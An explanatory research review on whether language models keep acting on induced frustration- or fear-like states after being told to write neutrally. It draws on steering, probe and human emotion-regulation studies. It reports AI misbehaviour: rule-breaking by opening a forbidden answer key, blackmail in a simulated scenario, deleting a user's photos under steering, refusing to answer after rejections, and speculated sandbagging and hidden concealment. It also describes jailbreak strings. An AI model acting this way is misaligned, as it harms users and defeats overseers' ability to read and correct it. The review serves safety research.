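# Suppressing emotional wording while an induced affect-like state persists in language models

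## What is induced, what is suppressed and what is measured

Large language models sometimes write as if they were frustrated, afraid or pleased. Researchers can induce this deliberately, and they can also instruct a model to keep emotion out of its replies. It is much less clear whether the induction still affects the model's decisions once the instruction has removed the emotional wording.

In a simple case, a user asks a model for the capital of France and it answers correctly. The user says the answer is wrong, then rejects the model's next several attempts too. The user then tells the model to answer in flat language, without emotion, and offers it a choice between a certain sum of money and a 50:50 bet. The model names one option and nothing else. The question is whether it bets differently from a model whose answers weren't repeatedly rejected.

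If the difference in behaviour remains when the emotional words are gone, the model may be masking, which means hiding the expression of a state that still affects behaviour. People do this when they follow a display rule, a learned norm about when to show a feeling. If the difference disappears along with the emotional words, the emotion may have been only a style of writing.

The case combines elements of two studies. The rejections come from *Gemma Needs Help*, in which Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) answered models with lines like "No, that's not right. Try again." even after simple factual questions. The bet comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* by Marks and Vollberg (2026). Each study used only one of these, and neither included an instruction to write neutrally.

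Both studies also show where such an experiment could go wrong. When Soligo and colleagues rejected answers to impossible number puzzles seven times, a judge model found strong negative emotion in over 70% of the conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B, but in under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Most models may therefore show little emotion to suppress. Marks and Vollberg found that five of their nine chat models took the bet at least 94% of the time when its expected value (the average payout over many plays) was higher than the sure sum, which leaves little room for that rate to rise. A shift would be easiest to see when the bet and the sure sum have equal expected value, because most models then took the bet on 11% to 38% of trials.

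### What the model re-reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the stretch of tokens it can take into account at once, and in a chat that stretch holds the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end, and starts again with the slightly longer text. So at every step it goes back over both the prompt and its own output. (Real systems save intermediate results for the earlier tokens in what engineers call the KV cache, instead of computing them again. This is faster and doesn't change what the model can draw on.)

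This matters for the case above because the rejections are still in the context when the bet arrives, even after a flat reply. Unless somebody has tampered with the model's internals, the same text leads to essentially the same computation, so the model produces any state from the text and carries no separate mood alongside it. A changed bet after a flat reply would therefore show that the effect did not need emotional words in the reply, but not that a state outlived its cause, which is still in the context.

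The user's rejections start the model's frustration, and the model's own output amplifies it. Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note that the response had been omitted, and kept the user's rejections. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies to the impossible puzzles showed strong negative emotion, against about 80% when Gemma could see its earlier replies. When they instead kept the replies and replaced the rejections with "Okay" or "Continue", frustration stayed flat. The omission removed Gemma's failed attempts along with its outbursts, so it's not clear how much of the amplification comes from emotional wording. But an instruction to use neutral wording could plausibly weaken the state just by keeping distressed text out of the context, which would make a smaller effect on bets hard to interpret.

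### Steering and probes

For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Researchers with access to the activations can read or change them.

Changing them is called steering. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used a fairly typical recipe. They took short first-person passages, 56 for each of four pleasant states such as relief and four unpleasant ones such as dread, ran them through a model, and averaged the activations at a middle layer. The steering direction is

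v = (I − UᵀU)(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the averages for the pleasant and unpleasant passages, and the rows of U are the ten directions along which neutral passages vary most. The first bracket strips out variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Adding a multiple of v to the activations pushes the model toward the pleasant side and subtracting it pushes the other way, with no change to the prompt. Since any push of that size might disturb a model, Berg and Kaiser compared the results with pushes of equal size in random directions.

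A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is representing a concept such as fear. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered three models toward pain or sadness, and a probe told the two apart with 98% to 100% accuracy. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A further check is to steer the model along the probe's own direction and see whether the output changes to match. In *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines numerical self-ratings, a judge model had to pick out the reply steered toward the intended state. Its accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

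### Whose emotion

Research on emotion in language models covers at least three things, and people often cite results about one as if they were about another.

The emotion in a prompt may be the user's. For example, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" in front of a question about saving for a holiday, so any fear in the prompt belongs to the person asking.

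The emotion studied may be one the model recognises in a text. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) examines how models represent the feelings in Reddit comments and explicitly excludes emotions that the models themselves exhibit.

"Emotion" can also mean an affect-like state, which is whatever an induction changes inside a model that then changes its behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. This is the relevant meaning for the badgered model and its bet.

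In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model is in an induced state or has only recognised the user's emotion. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress in front of harmless requests and counted how often the model gave no substantive answer. The rate rose from 5.73% to 22.92% in Qwen3-8B, and from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B. These increases could have occurred because the distress put the models in a different state, or because the models recognised an upset person and offered comfort instead of an answer.

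Probes don't automatically help, because the fear that a model represents may belong to the user, a character in a story or a persona adopted for the conversation, rather than to the model itself (*Functional Emotion Without Character*, 2026). *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) is the best attempt to get around this. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a "pain" direction from 25 models and measured how strongly 420 short conversations activated it. Conversations in which someone mistreated the model, for instance by insulting it or rejecting its work, scored 0.43 standard deviations above the average of all the conversations, while those in which the user was suffering scored 0.60 below it. A fear direction scored higher for the user's suffering (0.38) than for mistreatment of the model (0.16). These models therefore seem to represent harm to themselves differently from harm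 to the user. However, the readings were taken just before the model speaks, so the pain direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next.

In Berg and Kaiser's test, by contrast, models "visited" two meaningless zones, with steering switched on for one of them, and later chose which to continue in. When the visits were rewritten so that a person called Maya made them, steering moved the model's choice about as much as when the model made them itself (0.99 to 1.08 times as much, in three models). This looks more like a value attached to a place than a mood of the model's. Such a value still counts as an affect-like state in the sense used here, because it changes what the model does.

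### Inducing and suppressing

The least invasive way to induce a state is with an imagined scene. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write a scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger without naming it, then inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own situation. The models then rated the affect for pleasantness and arousal as a manipulation check, a test of whether the induction had worked. Two of the six models gave overlapping ratings for anger and sadness, so Ho and colleagues left them out of the main experiment. But rating the emotion in a scene one has just written mostly tests recognition, so a model could pass without any change in how it makes decisions.

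Emotional prefixes, like the ones Zhao and colleagues used, are easier to apply but seem to have little effect. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of a set of school maths problems with no prefix, and between 94.6% and 95.1% with one, depending on the emotion.

Hostile feedback has a larger effect, at least on Gemma. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, and then a chance to break a rule. It broke a rule in 65% of cases after rejections and 49% after neutral replies, and nearly all of the difference came from opening a forbidden answer key. One problem with this kind of induction is that rejections also inform the model that its answers keep failing, which gives it an ordinary reason to look up the right one, whether or not it is upset. The same problem applies to the bet, where a model might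 become cautious simply because it now has grounds to doubt its judgement.

Steering avoids that problem because nobody tells the model anything. But it requires access to the activations, and the resulting state may be stronger than any that a conversation would produce.

The most direct way to suppress emotional wording is to tell the model to use neutral language while leaving the rest of the task unchanged. This is easy to confuse with telling the model to be calm, which targets the state as well as the wording. Soligo and colleagues tried reassuring prompts, such as telling Gemma that it was "naturally calm and centered", and these roughly halved its average frustration score. If behaviour also changed under such a prompt, nobody could tell whether the model was calmer or only masking its state.

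A restricted answer format keeps emotional wording out of the answer itself. Berg and Kaiser accepted only the name of a zone, and Ho and colleagues had models put their choice inside a tag. The format does not always restrict the text around the answer, and some of the agents in Ho and colleagues' experiment wrote brief reasoning before each choice.

The remaining method is preference training (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred kind more likely. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs to cut the share of Gemma's responses that expressed strong frustration from 35% to 0.3%. Unlike an instruction, training changes the model itself, so it could remove the state or only its expression.

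### What to measure

Once the wording is flat, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. These are the usual candidates.

| Measure | What the researcher scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option the model picks, or how much more probable it makes one than the other | Berg and Kaiser: which of two zones to continue in |
| Risk taking | How often the model prefers a bet to a sure sum, or draws from card decks with large losses | Marks and Vollberg; Ho and colleagues |
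| Refusal | The share of harmless requests that get no substantive answer | Miao and colleagues |
| Accuracy | Correct answers on standard tests | Zhao and colleagues |
| Probe reading | How strongly the activations represent a concept such as frustration | Jhaveri and colleagues |
| Self-report | The model's own rating or description of its state | Marks and Vollberg: from −50, very unhappy, to +50, very happy |

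The measures often disagree, and self-report does worst. Ferrara offered the steered Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. When steered toward pain, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when steered toward sadness. When asked what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Ratings of how an outcome would feel are not a much better guide to choices. In Marks and Vollberg's study, eight of nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, but the asymmetry largely disappeared when the models had to choose, and their ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

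The disagreement between probes and wording most relevant to the badgered model is in Jhaveri and colleagues' data. Probes for frustration and desperation, read on the reply just before Gemma had a chance to misbehave, predicted whether it would. Each extra standard deviation in the probe reading went with about 30% higher odds of misbehaviour. A judge's score for the frustration visible in the reply did not predict misbehaviour, so the wording was a poor guide to behaviour even though nobody had asked Gemma to tone it down. These results don't establish whether the state the probes detect causes the misbehaviour. Steering Gemma toward desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, the same as steering it in a random direction, but the steering was slight, so this is weak evidence either way.

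None of these measures settles whether a model feels anything. Marks and Vollberg state that their ratings are not evidence of feeling. Berg and Kaiser, whose evidence comes from models' choices rather than self-reports, doubt that any behavioural result could establish experience. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outbursts reflect coherent internal states, deliberate roleplay or patterns learned from human writing about frustration.

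## The masking view: the state outlasts its words

The masking view holds that an induction changes something inside the model, that this change affects both wording and decisions, and that an instruction to write neutrally removes only the effect on wording.

The idea of masking comes from people, who often hide their feelings. In 1969, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen wrote about display rules, under which a person may exaggerate a feeling, tone it down, show nothing, or show a different one. A textbook chapter, *Emotion Regulation*, gives the example of a person who gets a disappointing present from their parents and puts on a neutral or joyful face. The person is still disappointed and may well never use the present.

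Chat models may have learned their own rules about which emotions to display. Soligo and colleagues had chat models and their base models, the versions from before assistant training, continue the same half-finished replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration. Chat training raised the amount in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When a half-finished answer to a number puzzle was still neutral in tone, the Gemma chat model expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the Qwen and OLMo chat models. Qwen and OLMo may have learned to hide something that Gemma shows, or their training could just as well have removed whatever produced the frustration. Nobody can tell from the wording which happened.

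### Hiding a feeling and changing it

Psychologists can distinguish a person's emotional state from its outward expression by asking how the person feels and measuring the body as well as watching the face. The standard experiment, reported in James Gross's *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (1998), starts from a model in which a person evaluates a situation, the evaluation sets off tendencies to feel, act and react physically, and these tendencies produce the visible response. Reappraisal means reinterpreting the situation so that less emotion arises, while suppression means holding back the outward signs of an emotion already under way.

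Gross showed 120 students a one-minute film of an arm amputation. A third only watched. Another third received the reappraisal instruction, to "try to adopt a detached and unemotional attitude" and to concentrate on the technical aspects so that they wouldn't feel anything. The rest received the suppression instruction, "try your best not to let those feelings show", and were told to behave so that an observer couldn't tell they felt anything. Four raters who didn't know the instructions scored videotapes of the students. The students rated their own disgust and 15 other emotions, and sensors recorded their physical reactions.

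| | Watched | Reappraised | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in visible disgust (raters' scores) | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Disgust felt (students' own ratings) | comparison group | lower | no significant difference |
| Rise in skin conductance | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Fall in finger pulse amplitude | 3.25 | 2.70 | 6.08 |

Both instructions reduced the students' facial expressions, but only reappraisal reduced their disgust. The suppressors felt about as much disgust as the students who just watched, and they showed more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. The reappraisers were indistinguishable from the watchers on the physical measures. So even in people, feeling and physiology don't always change together.

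Gross attributes the suppressors' extra arousal to the work of holding the response back, so it is not proof of a stronger hidden emotion. In an earlier experiment, *Hiding feelings*, Gross and Levenson (1997) showed neutral, sad and amusing films to 180 people and had half of them hide their reactions. Hiding had no physical effect during the neutral film but raised sympathetic activation during the emotional ones. Keeping a straight face therefore seems to be taxing only when there is an emotion to hide. The same comparison makes sense for models. If an instruction to use neutral wording changes a model's bets when nobody has induced a state, the instruction is doing more than hiding one.

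Suppression can also change the feeling itself. In the same experiment, people who hid their reactions reported less amusement. *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation*, an overview from 2014, finds across experiments that suppression reduces positive feelings and leaves negative ones unchanged. (According to the textbook chapter, however, suppression increases negative feelings.) The human analogy therefore fits frustration or fear better than it fits a good mood.

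Hiding a feeling can also interfere with other mental work. Richards and Gross (1999), in *Composure at Any Cost?*, found that suppression impaired people's incidental memory (memory for things they had not set out to learn) for information they received while suppressing. According to the 2014 overview, reappraisal leaves memory unchanged or improves it. The effect of suppression makes it harder to use accuracy as the sign of a masked state. If a badgered model does worse on a test after an instruction to write neutrally, the cause might be either the frustration or the instruction.

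### Hidden feelings and choices

These experiments measured feelings, bodily responses and memory, but the masking view is about choices. There is less human evidence on how hiding a feeling affects choices, because the main findings concern people who changed the feeling instead.

Heilman, Crişan and colleagues (2010), in *Emotion Regulation and Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, induced fear and disgust in people and then tested them on two gambling tasks. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst the balloon and lose the winnings. People who had reappraised their fear or disgust took more risks. They also did better in the early part of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from card decks and gradually learn which ones lose money. In a second study, naturally occurring negative emotions made people more cautious with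 the balloon, and reappraisal weakened this effect.

Heilman and colleagues think reappraisal changes decisions because it is better at reducing the felt emotion. If they are right, people who only hide their fear should stay cautious because they still feel it, as the masking view predicts. But this is an inference from what reappraisal does. A direct test would have to compare the bets of people who hide their fear with those of people who show it.

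Even the direction of the effect is unsettled. *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity* (2019) linked reappraisal to less risky choices and suggested, as one explanation, that the effort of managing an emotion puts people in a more controlled frame of mind, which carries over into the decision. *Why Do We Take Risks?* says the relation between how people habitually regulate emotion and their risk taking is not entirely established. The test for masking should therefore be whether the difference made by the induction, in either direction, persists under the instruction to suppress emotional wording, not whether the model becomes more cautious.

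The closest human parallel to the badgered model comes from an experiment in political psychology. In *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes*, Lee, Sohn and Fowler (2013) showed 139 people seven disgusting photographs, of subjects such as a cockroach and a dirty toilet. They told some participants to reappraise, told some to hide their feelings, and gave others no instruction about emotion. Then they asked how much considerations such as purity and decency matter in judging right and wrong. The experiment therefore includes an induced emotion, a suppression condition and a later judgment that is not about the photographs.

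Reappraisers were less disgusted than the control group (−0.40 against 0.13) and gave purity less weight (−0.38 against 0.15). When Lee and colleagues accounted for felt disgust, the estimated effect of reappraisal on purity judgments shrank by about a third. This supports the idea that feelings carry over into unrelated judgments, and that changing the feeling changes the judgments. But the contrasts they report for this experiment compare reappraisal with control, and the masking question requires comparing suppression with control. The analysis also included only 32 suppressors, so finding no difference between those groups would have been weak evidence that they were alike.

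Only 32 people were left in the suppression group because many hadn't followed their instructions. When Lee and colleagues asked participants which strategy they had actually used, 15 of the 47 in the suppression group named a different one, compared with 2 of the 45 in the reappraisal group. About a third of the adults asked simply to hide their feelings therefore reported doing something else, even though they had just read the request. A language model asked for neutral wording might well do something other than hiding too.

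### The argument for models

Applied to language models, the argument for masking goes like this:

1. An induction, such as repeated rejection, changes the model's activations.
2. The changed activations affect both the words the model chooses and the decisions it makes.
3. The neutral-wording instruction affects only the words.
4. So the effect on decisions remains after the emotional words have gone.

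The masking view doesn't require the whole effect to remain, and only the effect's disappearance would count clearly against it. Suppose that badgering makes a model take the bet 10 percentage points less often, with 6 of those points coming directly from the changed activations and 4 from the model re-reading its own distressed replies. An instruction that removed all the distressed wording would eliminate the 4 points and leave the 6.

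An induction changes a model's activations, as any new text does. The interesting claim is that this change is more than a record that the user is annoyed. Tagliabue and colleagues found that mistreating the model raised its "pain" reading, while the user's suffering lowered it, which is some evidence for this claim.

There is also fairly good evidence that such changes can affect decisions. Berg and Kaiser's steering altered choices between zones with no emotional content. At Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues identified internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a simulated corporate scenario. Steering it toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it in the opposite direction lowered the rate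 to 0%. In Jhaveri and colleagues' study, however, steering Gemma slightly toward desperation had no more effect than steering it in a random direction.

Gross, the psychologist whose experiments supply the human model, co-wrote that commentary, and he isn't persuaded that Claude has emotions even in a functional sense. He and Goldenberg argue that emotions interpret a situation in light of its context and also reorganise how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. But brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so they think a stable "fear" direction looks more like the learned meaning of a word than a state. As for reorganising the mind, they object that each pass through the network has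 a fixed structure, and that emotion representations influence the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

The masking view can withstand most of these objections. It requires a change that alters decisions and persists when the wording is flat, whether or not psychologists would call that change an emotion. The objection about fixed structure also seems hasty. At every step, a model of this kind uses its activations to compute how much weight each earlier token gets, so an induced state could narrow what the model takes into account even though its structure never changes. Researchers could measure whether this happens. The comparison with other features of the context is harder to answer, because rejections also give a model ordinary reasons to be cautious.

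The weakest step, however, is the claim that the instruction affects only the words. A person can hold their face still while a feeling continues because the two are partly separate. A model has no face, and it processes the instruction as more text in its context, with the same machinery it uses for the rejections. A request for flat, professional prose might evoke settings in which people also make sober decisions. The instruction would then change the bet as well as the wording, which would make it more like reappraisal than suppression.

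A researcher who wanted a neutral reply might write "be objective and unemotional", which is close to Gross's instruction for *reappraisal*. The suppression instruction mentioned only what an observer could see. If the effect on bets disappeared after a request to be unemotional, this would therefore be weak evidence against masking.

The position of the instruction probably matters too. In most chat models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An instruction that comes after the rejections can't change what the model computed while reading them, only how it uses the result. An instruction at the start of the conversation can affect how the model processes every rejection. Masking is therefore more likely with the late instruction, although that instruction still comes before the model's decision and can change it.

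Soligo and colleagues found that training only the layers from 40 onward did little to reduce Gemma's outbursts, which suggests that emotional wording is not a separate late step that can be removed on its own. But wording and behaviour can diverge even without an instruction to suppress emotion. Jhaveri and colleagues' probes predicted Gemma's misbehaviour, while its visible frustration did not. An instruction could plausibly widen that gap.

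Masking is harder to check in a model than in a person. Gross's participants could report their disgust on a questionnaire because the instruction to suppress it covered only their outward behaviour. A model's rating of its own state is also text, so the instruction may make that rating more neutral too. The nearest equivalent of Gross's finger sensors is a probe on the activations, read with and without the instruction. If the reading falls as far as the emotional wording does, the instruction has probably changed the state. If the reading stays high and the bets stay shifted, masking becomes much more plausible, though a model writing a character who hides feelings could produce the same pattern.

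### Hidden emotions as a safety risk

Soligo and colleagues warn about masking in future models. A model might learn not to express anger or disgust toward a user while still having the internal state, and then act on that state in ways that are unsafe and hard to predict. They speculate that such a model could withhold effort on tasks it found frustrating, give worse answers out of fear during an evaluation, or refuse safety-critical instructions from a user who seemed hostile.

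They see early signs of emotion turning into coherent behaviour. After repeated rejections, Gemini Flash wrote, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". This is a nuisance, but the user can see what has happened and why. A masked version of the same reaction might look like an ordinary refusal or an honest attempt that failed.

Gross makes a similar point about people. Someone who sees that they have made a friend angry can apologise. If the friend hides the anger, the other person may carry on as before, and the friend may stay angry or become angrier. Developers similarly read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Soligo and colleagues therefore warn especially against training emotion out of the reasoning, which could remove the signs and leave the cause in place.

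It is less clear how much to worry about masking in current models. Soligo and colleagues suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't manage its outputs strategically, and their training seems to have reduced the internal signs of emotion along with the emotional wording. Masking is a greater concern in models capable enough to appear composed while the state persists.

Some critics reject the assumption that suppression leaves a harmful state behind. They point out that training people to suppress angry, anxious or depressive thoughts generally helps them and can reduce negative thoughts and feelings for months, while encouraging angry people to vent tends to make them angrier. The finding about venting fits Gemma rather well, since its frustration grew much less when it couldn't see its earlier replies.

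But suppressing a thought is different from suppressing an expression. Someone who learns to stop a recurring fear from coming to mind has less fear to hide, while someone who keeps a straight face during an amputation film still feels disgust. The evidence that thought suppression helps is therefore compatible with Gross's finding that hiding disgust doesn't reduce it. In *Reappraising suppression*, Lemaire, El-Hage and Frangou (2014) similarly distinguish suppressing the behaviour that expresses an emotion from suppressing the experience itself. They studied suppression of the experience in 101 healthy adults because the bad reputation of suppressing the behaviour may not apply to it. Thought suppression isn't reliably benign, though. Gross cites Daniel Wegner's work on it as a warning that trying to control one's own mental processes can have paradoxical effects.

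The line between suppressing a thought and hiding its expression is harder to draw for a language model, because some of its thinking consists of text. If the neutral-wording instruction covers the written reasoning as well as the answer, it keeps distressed thoughts out of the context the model reads next, which resembles thought suppression. If it covers only the final answer, it is closer to keeping a straight face. Neither version covers all of the model's processing, since much of the computation happens between tokens and is never written down.

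## The imitation views: the words are all there is, or a composed character is being written

People who say that a model only imitates emotion may mean one of two things. Surface imitation is the view that the model has learned only a style of writing. On this view, emotional prompts produce emotional phrases, and those phrases cause any later change in the model's behavior. Character simulation is the view that the model predicts what a particular person would say and do in the situation. Human writing includes many frightened people who speak calmly but act on their fear, so a model imitating them could answer in neutral words and still change its bet. Only surface imitation implies that the bet should return to normal once the emotional words are gone.

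### Surface imitation

A model trained to predict text learns which words tend to follow which. In human writing, a string of rejections often comes before an exasperated reply, so a model whose answers are repeatedly rejected writes one and then continues from it. In Soligo and colleagues' study, one of Gemma's milder outbursts included the words "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement". A model that has just written "I give up" will probably stop trying, because that is what usually happens next in such passages. This explanation does not require a state of frustration.

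Opening words can have this effect. Attackers have found strings of near-gibberish that get chat models to comply with harmful requests. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that the attackers chose these strings to make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's instructions". After that opening, the model tends to comply. The Gemma results also fit this account, since the model's outbursts became much rarer when it couldn't see its earlier replies.

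But models do not usually escalate after one emotional phrase. When Soligo and colleagues gave the base models partial replies to text questions that broke off at the first emotional words, only 5% (Qwen), 8% (Gemma) and 14% (OLMo) of the continuations expressed strong frustration.

Surface imitation could also explain the evidence from probes, because a probe that finds "fear" in a model's activations may only be detecting which words tend to appear together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers summarising which other words a word tends to appear near. Each word has one fixed list, so "sharp" gets the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a story, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, ignoring their order. A model wrote the stories, with instructions to convey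 one of twelve emotions without naming it. On new topics, the right emotion could be identified from the averages for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% by guessing.

Barenholtz ran a similar check on the sentences behind Tagliabue and colleagues' "pain" direction. Given one sentence about pain and one control sentence, the averages ranked the pain sentence higher 85% to 88% of the time. The 25 language models did so 91% to 100% of the time, and they also separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the averages did poorly. So the models represent more than the averages capture, but much of what a probe detects is available from vocabulary alone. A raised probe reading after a flat reply is therefore weaker evidence of a persisting state than it seems, because the words of the user's rejections are still in the context.

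Barenholtz explicitly excludes steering and behaviour from the test, and surface imitation explains these least well. Berg and Kaiser's steering changed models' choices even though the answer format left no room for an emotional phrase that could have caused the change.

Surface imitation is a distinct view only if the model's own emotional phrases cause the change in its bet. A defender could loosen the view and say that the user's "wrong" directly makes the words "sure sum" more likely, as "storm" makes "umbrella" more likely, with no emotional phrase in between. That may well be true, but then the bet should stay changed after a flat reply, as the masking view predicts, and the induction would already have produced an affect-like state.

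### Character simulation

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat model is best understood as playing a role. Before the conversation, the developer inserts a hidden preamble describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as someone fitting that description would. The conversation then adds to or overwrites that description. If a user sets up a love triangle, for example, the model can draw on the many rejected lovers in its training text.

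Repeated rejection also sets up a familiar scene in which an employee keeps failing in front of an impatient boss. When the boss demands a plain answer, many employees would compose themselves, answer plainly and choose the safe option, so the model's flat wording is part of portraying such an employee.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the comparison with acting is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance, while a model commits to no single character. In their example, a model playing twenty questions hasn't picked an object for the player to guess. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

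A hidden feeling could be like the hidden object. After a flat reply, the conversation fits a person who is calm, one who is frightened and hiding it, and one who has stopped caring. The model might bet like any of them on a given run. Its average bet over many runs would shift only if the rejections had made some of these people more likely than others.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and left open whether their account still holds after later training. Marks and colleagues think it mostly does. In their persona selection model, an AI learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to.

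Part of Marks and colleagues' evidence concerns emotion. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy at finishing difficult debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it reasoned worse when it did. The researchers know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly reward such expressions, and panic doesn't seem to help Gemini. They conclude that the models are probably predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would express.

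Researchers at Anthropic have also found internal features that respond both to the Assistant's situation and to characters in stories. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a "panic" feature that is active when Claude 3.5 Haiku faces a threat of shutdown and when people in a story panic. Another feature, for "holding back one's true thoughts", is active when Claude Opus 4.5 does not reveal information it has and when people in a story conceal their thoughts or feelings. Researchers could usefully test whether an instruction to use neutral wording activates this second feature after an induction.

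Models can write a character whose bland words hide something. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep quiet about paperclips, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Making paperclips is a stock goal for dangerous AIs in stories, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude that goal. A frightened assistant that sounds calm could be a stock character too. But the researchers had told the model that there was a secret, so the test doesn't show that a model writes concealment unprompted.

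Badgering might also change which character is speaking. Lu and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' activations with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. Emotional conversations could move a model away from that extreme, and it then behaved less like the Assistant. If badgering does the same, the changed bet may come from a different character rather than from the Assistant in a bad mood. This would also explain how a request for professional prose could change the bet along with the wording.

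### When a flat tone implies a hidden feeling

Developers who train a model to be less emotional may instead lead it to simulate a character who hides emotions. *The Persona Selection Model* considers an assistant trained to be warm and personable but to deny having emotions. Most people would suspect someone like that of hiding their feelings, and the paper predicts that the model will treat the Assistant the same way. Similarly, if developers train the Assistant to respond eagerly to aggressive users, the model may portray it as frustrated and lying about it, and perhaps as more deceptive in general.

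In an online discussion of Soligo and colleagues' findings, one commenter applied this reasoning to distress. The commenter suggested that if a persona stays flat in distressing situations, the model's best explanation may be that the persona is hiding fear or harbouring something like resentment, and that this could harm its later behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. The commenter offered no data.

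The guess is reasonable, though, because models do seem to generalise from what a behaviour implies about a character. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which gave the character an innocent reason for writing it.

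An instruction to "use plain technical language" might give the character a reason to sound flat that doesn't involve hiding feelings. But "keep your feelings out of your answer" implies that the character has feelings. If character simulation is right, an instruction that mentions feelings could create the concealment a researcher hopes to detect, even in a model that nobody has badgered.

### Does a concealing character differ from masking?

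The two cases may be impossible to tell apart within a single conversation, because in both the model answers flatly, the bet changes, and the reading from a frustration probe may stay high.

Suppose an upset actor plays a calm character. If the actor's mood affects the performance, that is masking in the full sense, because the emotion belongs to the actor rather than the character. But the playwright may instead have written a character who is upset beneath a calm surface, in which case the actor can be content. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction between faithful actors, who set their own goals aside while in character, and unfaithful ones, who might have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. They also describe a view with no actor, in which the model simulates the Assistant as neutrally as the laws of physics govern a person.

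The two explanations lead to different predictions when the prompt describes the character as sincerely untroubled. If a state is leaking, the character's wording should still shift, but if the model is only writing the character well, there should be no shift. The absence of a shift would be hard to interpret, because the description may have calmed the state itself. A leaking state might also affect text that isn't meant to be in the Assistant's voice.

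Marks and colleagues report a case of this last kind, though it concerns preferences rather than emotion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to announce the result of a coin flip. Heads meant Claude would get a task it prefers (working out a dice probability), and tails meant one it dislikes (calculating how best to poison a city's water supply). The model continued the *user's* message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. This bias appeared across many variants, while the base model was typically close to 50:50.

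A fair coin would not favour Claude, so the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. I count this as some evidence of leakage, but the model could also be acting like an author who gives a favourite character good luck. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model simulates a whole story and not only the people in it.

Other behaviour gives little sign of anyone behind the character. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as if it came from a file of programming notes, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

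In practice, masking therefore differs from a concealing character in whether the state can affect only what one character does or anything the model writes in that context.

### Whose state is it?

Suppose that a simulated fear does change what a model chooses. Does it add anything to call the fear the model's own?

On one view, calling a model's behavior role-play adds nothing of practical importance. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals and no authentic voice behind its roles. But they concede that when role-play has real effects, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot". A person who has sent money to a fraudster's account gets little comfort from learning that the AI responsible was only playing a part. The same is true of a user whose harmless request is refused because a simulated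 character is afraid.

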